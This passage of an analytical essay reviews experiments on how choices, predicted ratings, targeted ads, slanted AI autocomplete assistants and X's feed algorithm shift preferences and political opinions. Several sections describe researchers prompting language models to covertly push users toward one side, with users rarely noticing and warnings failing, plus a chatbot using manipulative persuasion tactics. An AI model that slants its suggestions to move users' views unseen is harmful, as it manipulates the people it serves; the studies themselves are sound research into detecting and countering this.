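A music service's records have the same flaw as Brehm's experiment. Suppose the service estimates that a listener will like two songs equally, but the listener's true liking is 5.5 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The listener clicks the first song and plays it more often than the second over the following month. In the service's data, the listener had no preference before the click and had one afterwards. The click only gave the service a better estimate of an existing preference, but an analyst might conclude that it created the preference. Comparing users who clicked with users who did not is no better, because their tastes determined who clicked.

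The records are also less complete than a ranking of art prints. The students had all fifteen prints in front of them, whereas a service shows each user a small selection that it expects them to like. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) notes that a user may not have clicked on something because they never noticed it, so a missing click is poor evidence of dislike. Engineers can partly correct for this by weighting the data. For example, if a film had only one chance in ten of ending up in a user's record, each rating of it that does appear counts ten times. Such weights can correct for the service's choice of what to show, but to correct for the user's choice of what to click, they would have to take account of the user's true liking, which nobody has measured.

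The students who chose a print learned nothing new about it by choosing, so any change in their ranking would be an effect of the choice. But a listener who clicks on a song also hears music they might otherwise have missed, so any liking that results could come from exposure. Ordinary click logs don't separate these effects, but a platform could isolate the effect of choosing by borrowing Chen and Risen's design. It would play both songs to everyone, ask a random half of the listeners to pick one, measure everyone's liking, and only then ask the other half to pick.

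Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural research have contradicted. Clicks illustrate their complaint. Systems treat a click as a sign of what the user wanted, but if choosing also changes what people want, even slightly, a system that learns from clicks is partly measuring its own influence.

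An experience people did not choose can still shift their later choices. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants first said whether they would rather share their emotions with a human or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner. Of those who chatted with an AI, 70.1% later chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. This shift appeared whatever people had originally wanted. However, participants rated the AI above a human only if they had wanted an AI and got one, so some people became more willing to return to an AI without rating it above a human. Because the researchers recorded first choices before assigning partners, they could separate the effect of the conversation from existing preferences and from the effect of choosing a partner. If a phone company made an AI companion the default, it could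 presumably shift its customers' later choices in the same way.

### Choices that people never made

Researchers can also stop people's existing preferences from confusing the result by deceiving them about what they chose. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which one they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers then presented the rejected face as the participant's choice and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of cases. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers call this choice blindness.

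Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that the mistake carries over into later preferences. People became more likely to choose a face if they wrongly believed they had chosen it before. Chen and Risen's objection does little to weaken this result, because people's real choice had revealed a preference for the other face.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University that tested political views rather than choices between faces. The experiments had 140 and 232 participants, who each marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve policy statements, such as a proposal for the Swedish state to take schools back from local councils. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had secretly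 moved two of these marks to the other side of the scale, so that a supporter of the proposal appeared to be an opponent. Half of the participants only read out the statement and described their supposed position, while the other half also had to explain that position. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions again on paper shortly afterwards, and once more about a week later.

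| Shift towards the false answer, on a scale of 0 to 100 | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All altered answers compared with untouched ones, same session | 12.8 | 12.1 |
| All altered answers compared with untouched ones, one week later | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Accepted alterations compared with corrected ones, same session | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| Accepted alterations compared with corrected ones, one week later | 13.3 | 13.8 |
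| Accepted alterations where the person had changed sides a week later | 41% | 47% |
| Untouched answers where the person had changed sides a week later | 12% | 17% |

The comparison with untouched answers is the most trustworthy, because the software picked at random which answers to alter. It understates how far the altered answers that people accepted shifted, because it also includes the ones they corrected. If the corrected answers did not move at all, the accepted ones must have moved by about 9 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, a week after a conversation of a few minutes. Comparing accepted answers directly with corrected ones gives similar figures but is less reliable, because in the first experiment people had been less confident of the answers they went on to accept (56 out of 100, compared with 70), and weakly held opinions may drift more anyway. However, confidence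 did not predict how far opinions shifted, which is somewhat reassuring.

Strandberg and colleagues put a lot of weight on their finding that explaining a false answer increased its effect. When people accepted a false answer, their views moved about ten points further in the same session if they had explained it. That would fit biased scanning, because they had to think of arguments for their supposed view. But people who had to explain themselves also corrected more of the alterations (53% compared with 44% in the first experiment), so the ones they accepted may have concerned issues they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about three points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not shift more. Explaining may well strengthen the effect, but the evidence for this is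 much weaker than the evidence that false answers have an effect.

The researchers favour self-perception as the explanation. On this account, participants believed they had expressed an opinion and inferred that they held it. Unlike the students who wrote essays to order, they could not attribute what they had expressed to an instruction. But participants may simply have remembered where the mark had been and put the next one nearby. Showing another group the same marks as someone else's answers would help to separate the two explanations, because that group could not infer their own opinions from them. Memory for a mark should also fade over a week, and a good part of the effect did fade. In an earlier study with faces, by Taya and colleagues, the effect had disappeared after a week.

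All of these results concern attitudes to particular policies. Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether people could become more altruistic or patriotic by accepting and defending false reports of their own values. They note that some values seem to change slowly, around major life events, or not at all.

People who judge the answers of AI systems are also prone to choice blindness. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave fifty people this comparison task. Four times each, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning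 star" with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which garbled this by calling Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some of this is probably indifference. The participants were comparing two unfamiliar pieces of text, and only one was on screen when they justified their choice. They agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs just 56% of the time, which suggests that many comparisons were close. About 40% also showed some awareness of the manipulation, either at the time or in a later questionnaire. Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but bases this on earlier work with faces and politics. The experiment did not test whether people later preferred the kind of answer they had mistakenly defended.

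An assistant with a faulty memory could create the same situation by accident. The Lund experiments suggest that if it told users, "You said last week that you'd rather rent than buy", when they had said the opposite, they might quite often accept this and lean towards renting for a while. They would be less likely to accept such a mistake on a subject they felt strongly about.

### Adverts that describe their audience

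A system can also tell people, truthfully or not, what their behaviour implies about them. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed that an advert does this implicitly when people know they were shown it because of their browsing. Someone who knows that their browsing prompted an advert for hiking boots might think the advertiser sees them as an outdoor type, and start to agree.

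Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment with 188 students. The students spent ten minutes online, mostly on sites of their choice, and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told one group that the advert was based on their browsing, told another that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the third no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say the advert implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. The age and gender group were no keener on the coupon than the group given no explanation.

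This is a good control because every student had browsed and seen the same words, and the group told about age and gender also knew that someone had singled them out. The groups differed in whether the advert seemed to reflect something they had done. However, students could say that an advert implied they were sophisticated without believing that they were. An experiment with an advert for an environmentally friendly product comes closer to showing a change in the person. People who thought their browsing had triggered the advert felt more environmentally conscious, and were later more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause. Interest in the product can't easily explain the donations, because they had nothing to do with it.

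The effect depended on the label being plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. The adverts therefore seem to have strengthened a self-image that people already found partly believable, as self-perception theory would predict. The studies provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts. They also relied on telling people why they had received the advert, but online this is usually indicated by a small blue icon that few people understand, according to surveys.

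Strictly, this was an effect of exposure to a claim about oneself, not of acting, although the advert appeared to sum up a person's own behaviour. The browsing was the same in every group, and the difference came from what the researchers said about the advert. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* links the result to an older study, in which people who had donated were more likely to donate again if someone called them "charitable". There too, everyone had donated and only some received the label. Recommender systems constantly produce such labels, for instance by putting a row of films under the heading "Because you like slow, difficult dramas". Nobody in these experiments tested such headings, but they satisfy the main condition that Summers and colleagues identified, because they openly tie the selection to the user's own behaviour.

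### Ratings that pull other ratings

Many services display a predicted rating beside each item, and this number can affect how users later rate the item and how much they would pay for it. Adomavicius and colleagues summarise experiments in which they raised or lowered the displayed prediction and asked people to rate the item after trying it. Raising the prediction by one star raised the user's own rating by about 0.35 stars. This held for films, television programmes, songs and jokes, even when people gave their rating immediately after watching. When people named their own price for songs, an extra star increased what they would pay by almost 20%, even if they had to listen to a sample first.

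These ratings go back into the system. If a user would have given a film three stars and the service wrongly predicts four, the user will give it about 3.35. The service's error then looks like 0.65 of a star instead of a full star, and its next predictions use a rating it influenced.

When a user reads "4.2 stars" beside a film and ends up agreeing with that statement about their own taste, the effect resembles self-perception but is better understood as anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who first had to say whether it was more or less than 10% gave lower estimates than those who had to compare it with 65%. Self-perception involves inferring an attitude from one's own actions, and neither the people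 in the study nor the user had done anything from which to infer one.

The experiments also include a more direct test. Adomavicius and colleagues displayed either a personalised prediction or the average rating given by other people beside a set of jokes. Only the personalised prediction contains information about the user, so it could work as a label in the way that a targeted advert does. If people were drawing conclusions about themselves, it should have had a clearly larger effect, but both figures shifted people's ratings by about the same amount. When both appear together, people seem to give the personalised one more weight, which is some sign that they are drawing such conclusions, but the combined effect is no larger than that of either figure alone.

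Anchoring does not fully explain the effect either. The standard account is that people who are unsure of an answer start from the number they have seen and stop adjusting too soon, but people seem unlikely to be very unsure whether they enjoyed a joke they heard ten seconds ago. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest several other possibilities, including that a high prediction puts people in the mood to enjoy what follows. If so, the prediction changes how much people enjoy the joke as well as how they rate it. Part of the effect does seem to come from how people report their enjoyment, because it was weaker when the prediction appeared as a graphic and users answered with a number.

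When the researchers showed people a list labelled as their top recommendations, without any ratings, the label had no discernible effect on how much they liked the items. The experiment did not compare picking an item from the list with being given it, so it does not show whether the click matters. It is also unclear how long a displayed rating influences people, because most of the experiments measured its effect within a single session.

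## Writing assistants that suggest the next sentence

Unlike a predicted star rating, which can influence people's own ratings by showing them a number, an autocomplete tool suggests words at the cursor while they are still working out what to say. They can add the words to their message by pressing a key. A user who accepts a suggested sentence has both read it and stated it as their own opinion, and a later change of mind could come from reading it or from stating it.

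### An assistant with an opinion about social media

Earlier experiments found that slanted suggestions could make people's film and restaurant reviews more positive or more negative. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions could also change people's views on a public issue. The 1,506 American participants replied to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

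At the start, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for society or, for the other group of users, that it is bad. When a user argued firmly for the opposite view, the model tended to continue the user's argument, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the user's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool built on the same model would presumably have echoed its users more often, which is one reason to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory.

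Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the posts. People who wrote unaided argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with either assistant still wrote 63% of their sentences alone and 25% jointly with the model, and only 11.5% were entirely the model's. About one in four accepted none of its suggestions.

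A survey after the writing task asked, among other things, whether social media is good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. An effect of 0.22 means that the average user of the favourable assistant viewed social media more favourably than about 59% of the control group (no effect would give 50%). The shift in the posts was more than twice as large, at about 0.5. Judging these people's opinions by their posts would therefore overestimate how far the assistant had moved them.

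Jakesch and colleagues think self-perception may explain part of the shift. They point out that the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should win people over gradually. But a slanted suggestion can change a first sentence before it has convinced anybody, so this doesn't show when the writers' views changed. The researchers also found a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions. Those people were more likely to have agreed with the model in the first place, so the comparison doesn't show that accepting suggestions was the cause.

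Knowing participants' views before the task would have helped, but the researchers did not ask for them then because stating a position might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand. Even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, which suggests that some people whose views had shifted thought they had always held their new view.

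### Half a point on a five-point scale

A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, including four of the five researchers behind that study, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. The team had registered its plans in advance, and 2,582 people took part.

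In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers instructed to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before starting, then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose. People who used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes").

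The accounts of the study give no standardised effect size. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is fairly ordinary for such a short scale, half a point would be an effect of about 0.4, double the one from 2023. It would move a person who answered "not sure" halfway to the next answer up. That is a bigger change than most prompted acts have produced in experiments, but many people have no firm opinion about testing in schools.

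Unlike the 2023 experiment, the second one recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. They then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not move. After several weeks, people were less likely to remember their first answers well or feel bound by them.

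Some suggestions contained substantial arguments. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing with the claim that executions violate the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. For a participant who had never thought about the Eighth Amendment, this was new information, whether or not they accepted the suggestion.

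Most people did not notice the slant. Science News reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and according to Dolan most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of users noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% did when it opposed their view. But denials of influence are weaker evidence of hidden influence than they may seem, because many people may have correctly reported that their views had not changed, even though the average shifted by half a point.

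### Whether accepting the words matters

The group that read the AI's arguments in a fixed list partly tests whether exposure alone explains the shift. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who had the arguments suggested as they typed. If exposure alone explained the shift, both groups' attitudes should have moved by about the same amount.

But the groups differed in more than the chance to accept text by pressing tab. One group got a list of arguments before writing, while the other saw suggestions during the essay and so closer to the survey. The suggestions also continued the writer's own sentence, which made them more relevant than items on a list, and they appeared where the writer was already looking. Many people given a list of arguments before a paid task will skim it. Both groups wrote an essay, and the list group could use the listed arguments in theirs. The suggestions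 worked better than the list, but this could be because people accepted them or because people read them more carefully.

The research team seems to have become more cautious about explaining how the assistants influence users. The abstract of the preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributes the influence partly to assistants leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, drops that explanation and concludes only that making the biased information easier to recall does not fully account for the effect. It also describes the list as containing "similar" suggestions, while the preprint described it as containing the assistant's own. If the two groups read somewhat different sentences,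 that difference could explain part of the gap between them.

However, roughly 30% of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes also shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough even if people resist using them".

The people who accepted no suggestions selected themselves into this group, so comparing them with the control group mixes the effect of the suggestions with whatever made these people ignore them. In 2023, most of the people who turned down the assistant's suggestions disagreed with its position. If the same happened here, this group would have started further from that position than the control group did, on average, and the comparison would tend to hide a shift rather than create a false one. That makes the finding more believable. But others may have accepted nothing because they already agreed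 and had plenty to say, which would make the shift look bigger than it was.

Someone can accept none of the assistant's words and still argue for its side. They might read the sentence about cruel and unusual punishment, ignore it, and then write in their own words that the state shouldn't be cruel. On a theory such as self-perception or biased scanning, writing this sentence should change their attitude at least as much as pressing tab would. To find out whether exposure alone was enough to shift attitudes, the researchers would have to check whether people who accepted nothing still wrote essays that leaned towards the assistant's side, and whether attitudes also shifted among those whose essays did not.

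Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not identify the mechanism. Her candidates include cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning. She also told Dolan that the shift "had something to do with" people writing in more biased ways, but she based this on older psychology research. Her own data are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

### Writers who react

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do between seeing a suggestion and finishing a sentence. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant, then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

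Most of the nineteen participants began by remembering things, such as the friends they had made online during the pandemic. Then a suggestion appeared, usually within a second or two of a pause, and they stopped to read it. One trained writer complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." After that, participants often asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier to answer than what they thought about the subject. Many accepted a sentence if it did not contradict their views. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical sentences about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

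Afterwards people shortened the sentences, swapped in words they would normally use, or added an example from their own life. One man accepted two rather bland sentences about social media connecting people, felt he ought to explain why he had said so, and described his own experience. Even people who rejected a suggestion often wrote about its topic to argue against it. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing.

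Nearly all the writers felt in control because they could refuse or delete anything. They did decide which suggestions to keep, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested, and it left out half of the subject. The researchers compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that newspapers influence what readers think about more than what they think.

The session records show the same pattern on a larger scale. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the topics in the suggestions and 14.5% of those in the finished posts. People were also more likely to write about a suggested topic in their own words, typing about two more words on it without help for each extra suggestion. The assistant supplied 31% of the average post, but people using it finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote unaided, because they spent much of the time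 they saved on reading suggestions.

The link between the suggestions people saw and the words they wrote themselves is hard to interpret, because the model was continuing whatever the person had just typed. Someone who begins a post by describing a cousin who can't put her phone down will get more suggestions about addiction, but would have written more about addiction anyway. People who write longer posts also pause more often and so see more suggestions. Bhat and colleagues accept that this work is "not strictly causal". The comparison between the randomly assigned groups gives stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world.

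If this description is right, dissonance is a less likely explanation for the change in attitudes, because people who accept only suggestions they roughly agree with have little to feel inconsistent about. Biased scanning fits better, since many of the writers went on to find their own examples for the assistant's points. The suggestions would then influence people mostly by changing what they think through for themselves, and pressing tab would matter less than writing the next sentence. That would also fit the 39-laboratory replication, where being free to refuse made no difference.

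### Warnings that did not help

The second of the 2026 experiments also tested two remedies. Before the writing task, the researchers told some people that the assistant was biased. They told others straight after it. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones had worked against misinformation.

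The experiment may have been too small to detect a partial benefit from the warnings. It needed at least four groups (no assistant, and an assistant with no warning, with a warning before, or with a warning after), which leaves about 270 people in each if they were equal in size. If the standard deviation of people's attitude changes was about one point, the experiment could quite easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a third of the shift, but not of one that removed nearly all of it.

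The failure of the later warning is evidence about how the suggestions change people's views. On the self-perception account, people who learn that the assistant was biased should discount what they wrote with it. They apparently didn't, perhaps because they felt the words were their own, as Bhat's writers did, and thought the warning applied to more gullible people. The failure is much less surprising on the biased scanning account, because people who learn where an argument came from still remember it and still haven't considered the arguments for the other side.

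Warnings seem to work better when an AI argues with people openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gave people some protection against a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was pushing, compared with 3.3 points for people with it.

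Both studies involved conversation, where it's obvious which words are the machine's. In autocomplete, the machine's words continue the user's own, so a general warning leaves the user to work out which sentence to distrust. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning works only if it appears beside the biased suggestion, and the chatbot interface's success makes that more plausible. An autocomplete version might mark a sentence as one-sided or show the best counter-argument next to it, but it would have to avoid giving people too much extra to read while they are trying to think. The chatbot interface may also have seemed to succeed partly because people were reluctant to report that tactics they had just seen labelled as manipulation had worked on them.

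As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI. Bhat's interviews suggest this is sensible, because he recalls his own ideas before he sees the AI's. Nobody tested this in these experiments, though it would be easy to try.

### Adjectives for a job candidate

The same technique can work against a prejudice. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 Americans read equally strong résumés from "Jennifer" and "John" for a financial analyst job. Without being able to see the résumés, they then wrote about 150 words on each candidate using an autocomplete tool. Its suggestions about John were always neutral, while its suggestions about Jennifer were neutral for one group, stressed warmth for another ("friendly", "approachable"), and stressed competence for a third ("confident", "competitive"). People had to look at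 suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to accept any. They accepted about three quarters of them. Afterwards, they rated the candidates, chose one to hire, and recommended a starting salary for each.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Average offer to Jennifer | Average offer to John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warm | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competent | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

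Liu and colleagues conclude that suggesting competent traits eliminated the pay gap, because the gap was statistically significant in the other two groups but not in this one. This is weak evidence, because a gap of $356 remained and the study needed to show that it differed from $984 by more than chance would produce. The published figures imply a difference of about $630 with a standard error of about $450, which is well within chance. Half of that difference came from lower offers to John, even though the suggestions about him had not changed. The gap was also smaller in the group with warm suggestions than in the neutral group, although a stereotype about women should have widened it.

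Jennifer's hiring rate was 45% after competent suggestions, 41% after neutral ones and 40% after warm ones, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The clearest changes were in how warm she seemed. People who had received competent suggestions rated her as less warm and less friendly, and fewer of them expected to enjoy working with her. The researchers think this may be a backlash against a woman who seems too assertive. Another possible reason is that people could see their own written evaluations while they rated the candidates' traits, and an evaluation full of words like "confident" contains less evidence that somebody is friendly.

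The suggestions may also have carried false information. For the warm and competent groups, the researchers gave the model a copy of Jennifer's résumé in which they had altered her internship supervisor's letter to stress the relevant traits. Participants never saw that version, so a suggestion that praised Jennifer's courage in tackling hard tasks could look like a detail they had forgotten from the résumé. Anyone who then thought more of her was responding reasonably to bad evidence, and their opinion need not have changed because of what they wrote. People who accepted more suggestions did not make noticeably different salary offers or hiring decisions, which is slight evidence against any account that depends on the act of accepting. These were also judgements about one invented applicant, and nobody measured whether participants thought differently about women in finance afterwards.

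Suggestions also have less influence when they go against a strong expectation. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. In some scenarios, suggestions that challenged stereotypes, such as making the president a woman, led to more stories that challenged them. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, stories that followed it remained more common in every scenario. An assistant will therefore get more of its words into people's writing when it suggests what they already half expect, so even a tool with no slant could reinforce common assumptions.

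### Accept, copy or only read

All these experiments let people decide which suggestions to accept, which is realistic but makes it impossible to isolate the effect of accepting them. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups and show them all the same slanted sentences. The first group would accept the sentences into a post with a keypress. The second would see them at the same moments but copy them out by hand. The third would only read them, for just as long. A fourth group could read something irrelevant, to show how far opinions drift by themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) uses this kind of control. Readers rated their stance on political propositions before and after reading paragraphs, one of which was about an unrelated subject such as coral reefs.

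Nobody in the first three groups should write anything else on the subject before the survey. Otherwise the readers would put the ideas into their own sentences, as Bhat's writers did, and the groups would become alike again. If all three groups shifted equally, exposure would be enough to explain the effect of autocomplete. If copying shifted people more than reading did, but accepting did not, the likely reason would be that copying makes people pay attention to each word. If people who accepted the sentences shifted more than those who copied them, and only the accepted sentences appeared as the participants' own opinions, that would be the best evidence so far that putting one's name to a statement changes a person.

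The weakness of this design is that people who have to accept a sentence haven't chosen it. A second version could let everyone choose whether to accept suggestions and randomly vary only the effort, so that some people accept with one key and others have to open a menu first. More people would accept with the single key, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The researchers would then compare everyone in the two conditions, including those who accepted nothing.

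Such a study would need to be large. The whole effect in 2023 was about 0.2, so if accepting suggestions accounted for half of it, the study would have to detect a difference of 0.1 between two groups. Detecting a difference that small four times out of five takes nearly 1,600 people in each group. Participants would also need to answer questions again months later, because the existing experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing, and some influences of this kind are short-lived. Baumler and Daumé mention an experiment in which explanations from a biased AI made people's bids on rental homes less fair to Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once people no longer saw the AI's suggestions.

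The later survey should also cover more than the original topic. Someone who accepted a sentence about the cruelty of executions might, three months later, be slightly more opposed to the death penalty. If they had also become more concerned about solitary confinement and the treatment of farm animals, which the sentence never mentioned, that would be some evidence that one of their values had changed.

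## A feed that changed whom people followed: the experiment on X

Unlike accepting a suggested sentence, which changes one piece of writing, following an account changes what a person reads every day until they unfollow it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested how this affects people's political opinions (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). At the time, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, favoured posts likely to keep the user engaged and added some from accounts the user did not follow.

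The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them a feed to use for about seven weeks. They paid $2.50 to everyone who used the assigned feed and came back for a final survey. 4,965 people came back, and about 85% of them said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants (3,759 people) had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% (1,206 people) the chronological one. Because feeds were then assigned at random, the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the others.

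### Three groups that looked alike

| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
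| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The group that used the chronological feed from beginning to end stands out. Across all the questions about policies and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would put the average person who switched at about the 55th percentile of those who did not. In the second experiment, switching the algorithm off moved people by +0.02, a difference from zero that chance could easily explain. If switching it off had reversed the first effect, the shift should have been about −0.12. A small sample can't explain the missing reversal, because the second experiment had three times as many people as the first.

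Neither experiment found a change in party identification or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. That may be true, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would eventually shift.

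The ranking of policy areas looks more like a value than anything else that changed. People who switched the algorithm on gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime. But as Schwartz warned, such rankings can shift with current problems. Someone who reads more about immigration may rank it higher because it seems more urgent, while still judging it by the same standards.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls the effects small in Dolan's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (2026), but points out that they emerged in seven weeks and that people use these feeds for years. In *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa also asks what could happen over a few years. The table gives some reason to think the effect levels off. After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on already resembled those who had been using it all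 along. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

### From one tap to a different feed

To find out what the algorithm was showing people, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. At the start 784 people ran it, and at the end 599 did. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The feeds differed more in who was posting. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations supplied 11.3% and 26.7%.

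Some users then began to follow the people they were seeing. At the end of the study, 2,387 participants let the researchers list the accounts they followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not a larger number of liberal ones, although the algorithm had promoted both about as strongly. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, tells T-invariant, in *Social Networks*, that this is an indirect sign that right-wing posts really are more engaging. The result also means the algorithm did not determine the outcome alone, since users chose which promoted accounts to follow.

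The extension recorded both feeds whichever one a person was using, so the researchers could see what people who had used the algorithmic feed for seven weeks would find if they switched back to the chronological one. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of about 60%. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way in recordings from before the experiment.

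This indirect effect is about three times as large as the 2.9 points by which the algorithm itself raised the share of conservative posts. One reason may be that a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often. Suppose someone follows 200 accounts that each post once a day, and then follows an activist who posts twenty times a day. The activist now supplies 20 of every 220 posts, or 9% of the feed. If the user reads 100 posts a day, they will see nearly 450 of the activist's posts in seven weeks as a result of one tap. The estimate of the indirect effect is also imprecise, and the true figure could be close to 2.9 points.

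None of this requires a change in how users see themselves. They may have forgotten tapping "follow" by the next morning, but the posts will still arrive, so any resulting change of opinion is an effect of exposure. Self-perception could add to it if users looked at the list of accounts they follow and concluded that they must be rather conservative. In that case, one might expect party identification to shift at least slightly. It didn't, but most people probably know which party they support too well to infer it from a list of accounts.

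Following probably explains little of the change in opinion during the seven weeks. People on the algorithmic feed saw the promoted posts whether or not they followed anyone, and the rise in anti-Zelensky sentiment (7.4 percentage points) was twice the rise in the proportion of people following any conservative account (3.7 points). Following probably matters later, because it keeps similar posts in people's feeds after the algorithm is turned off.

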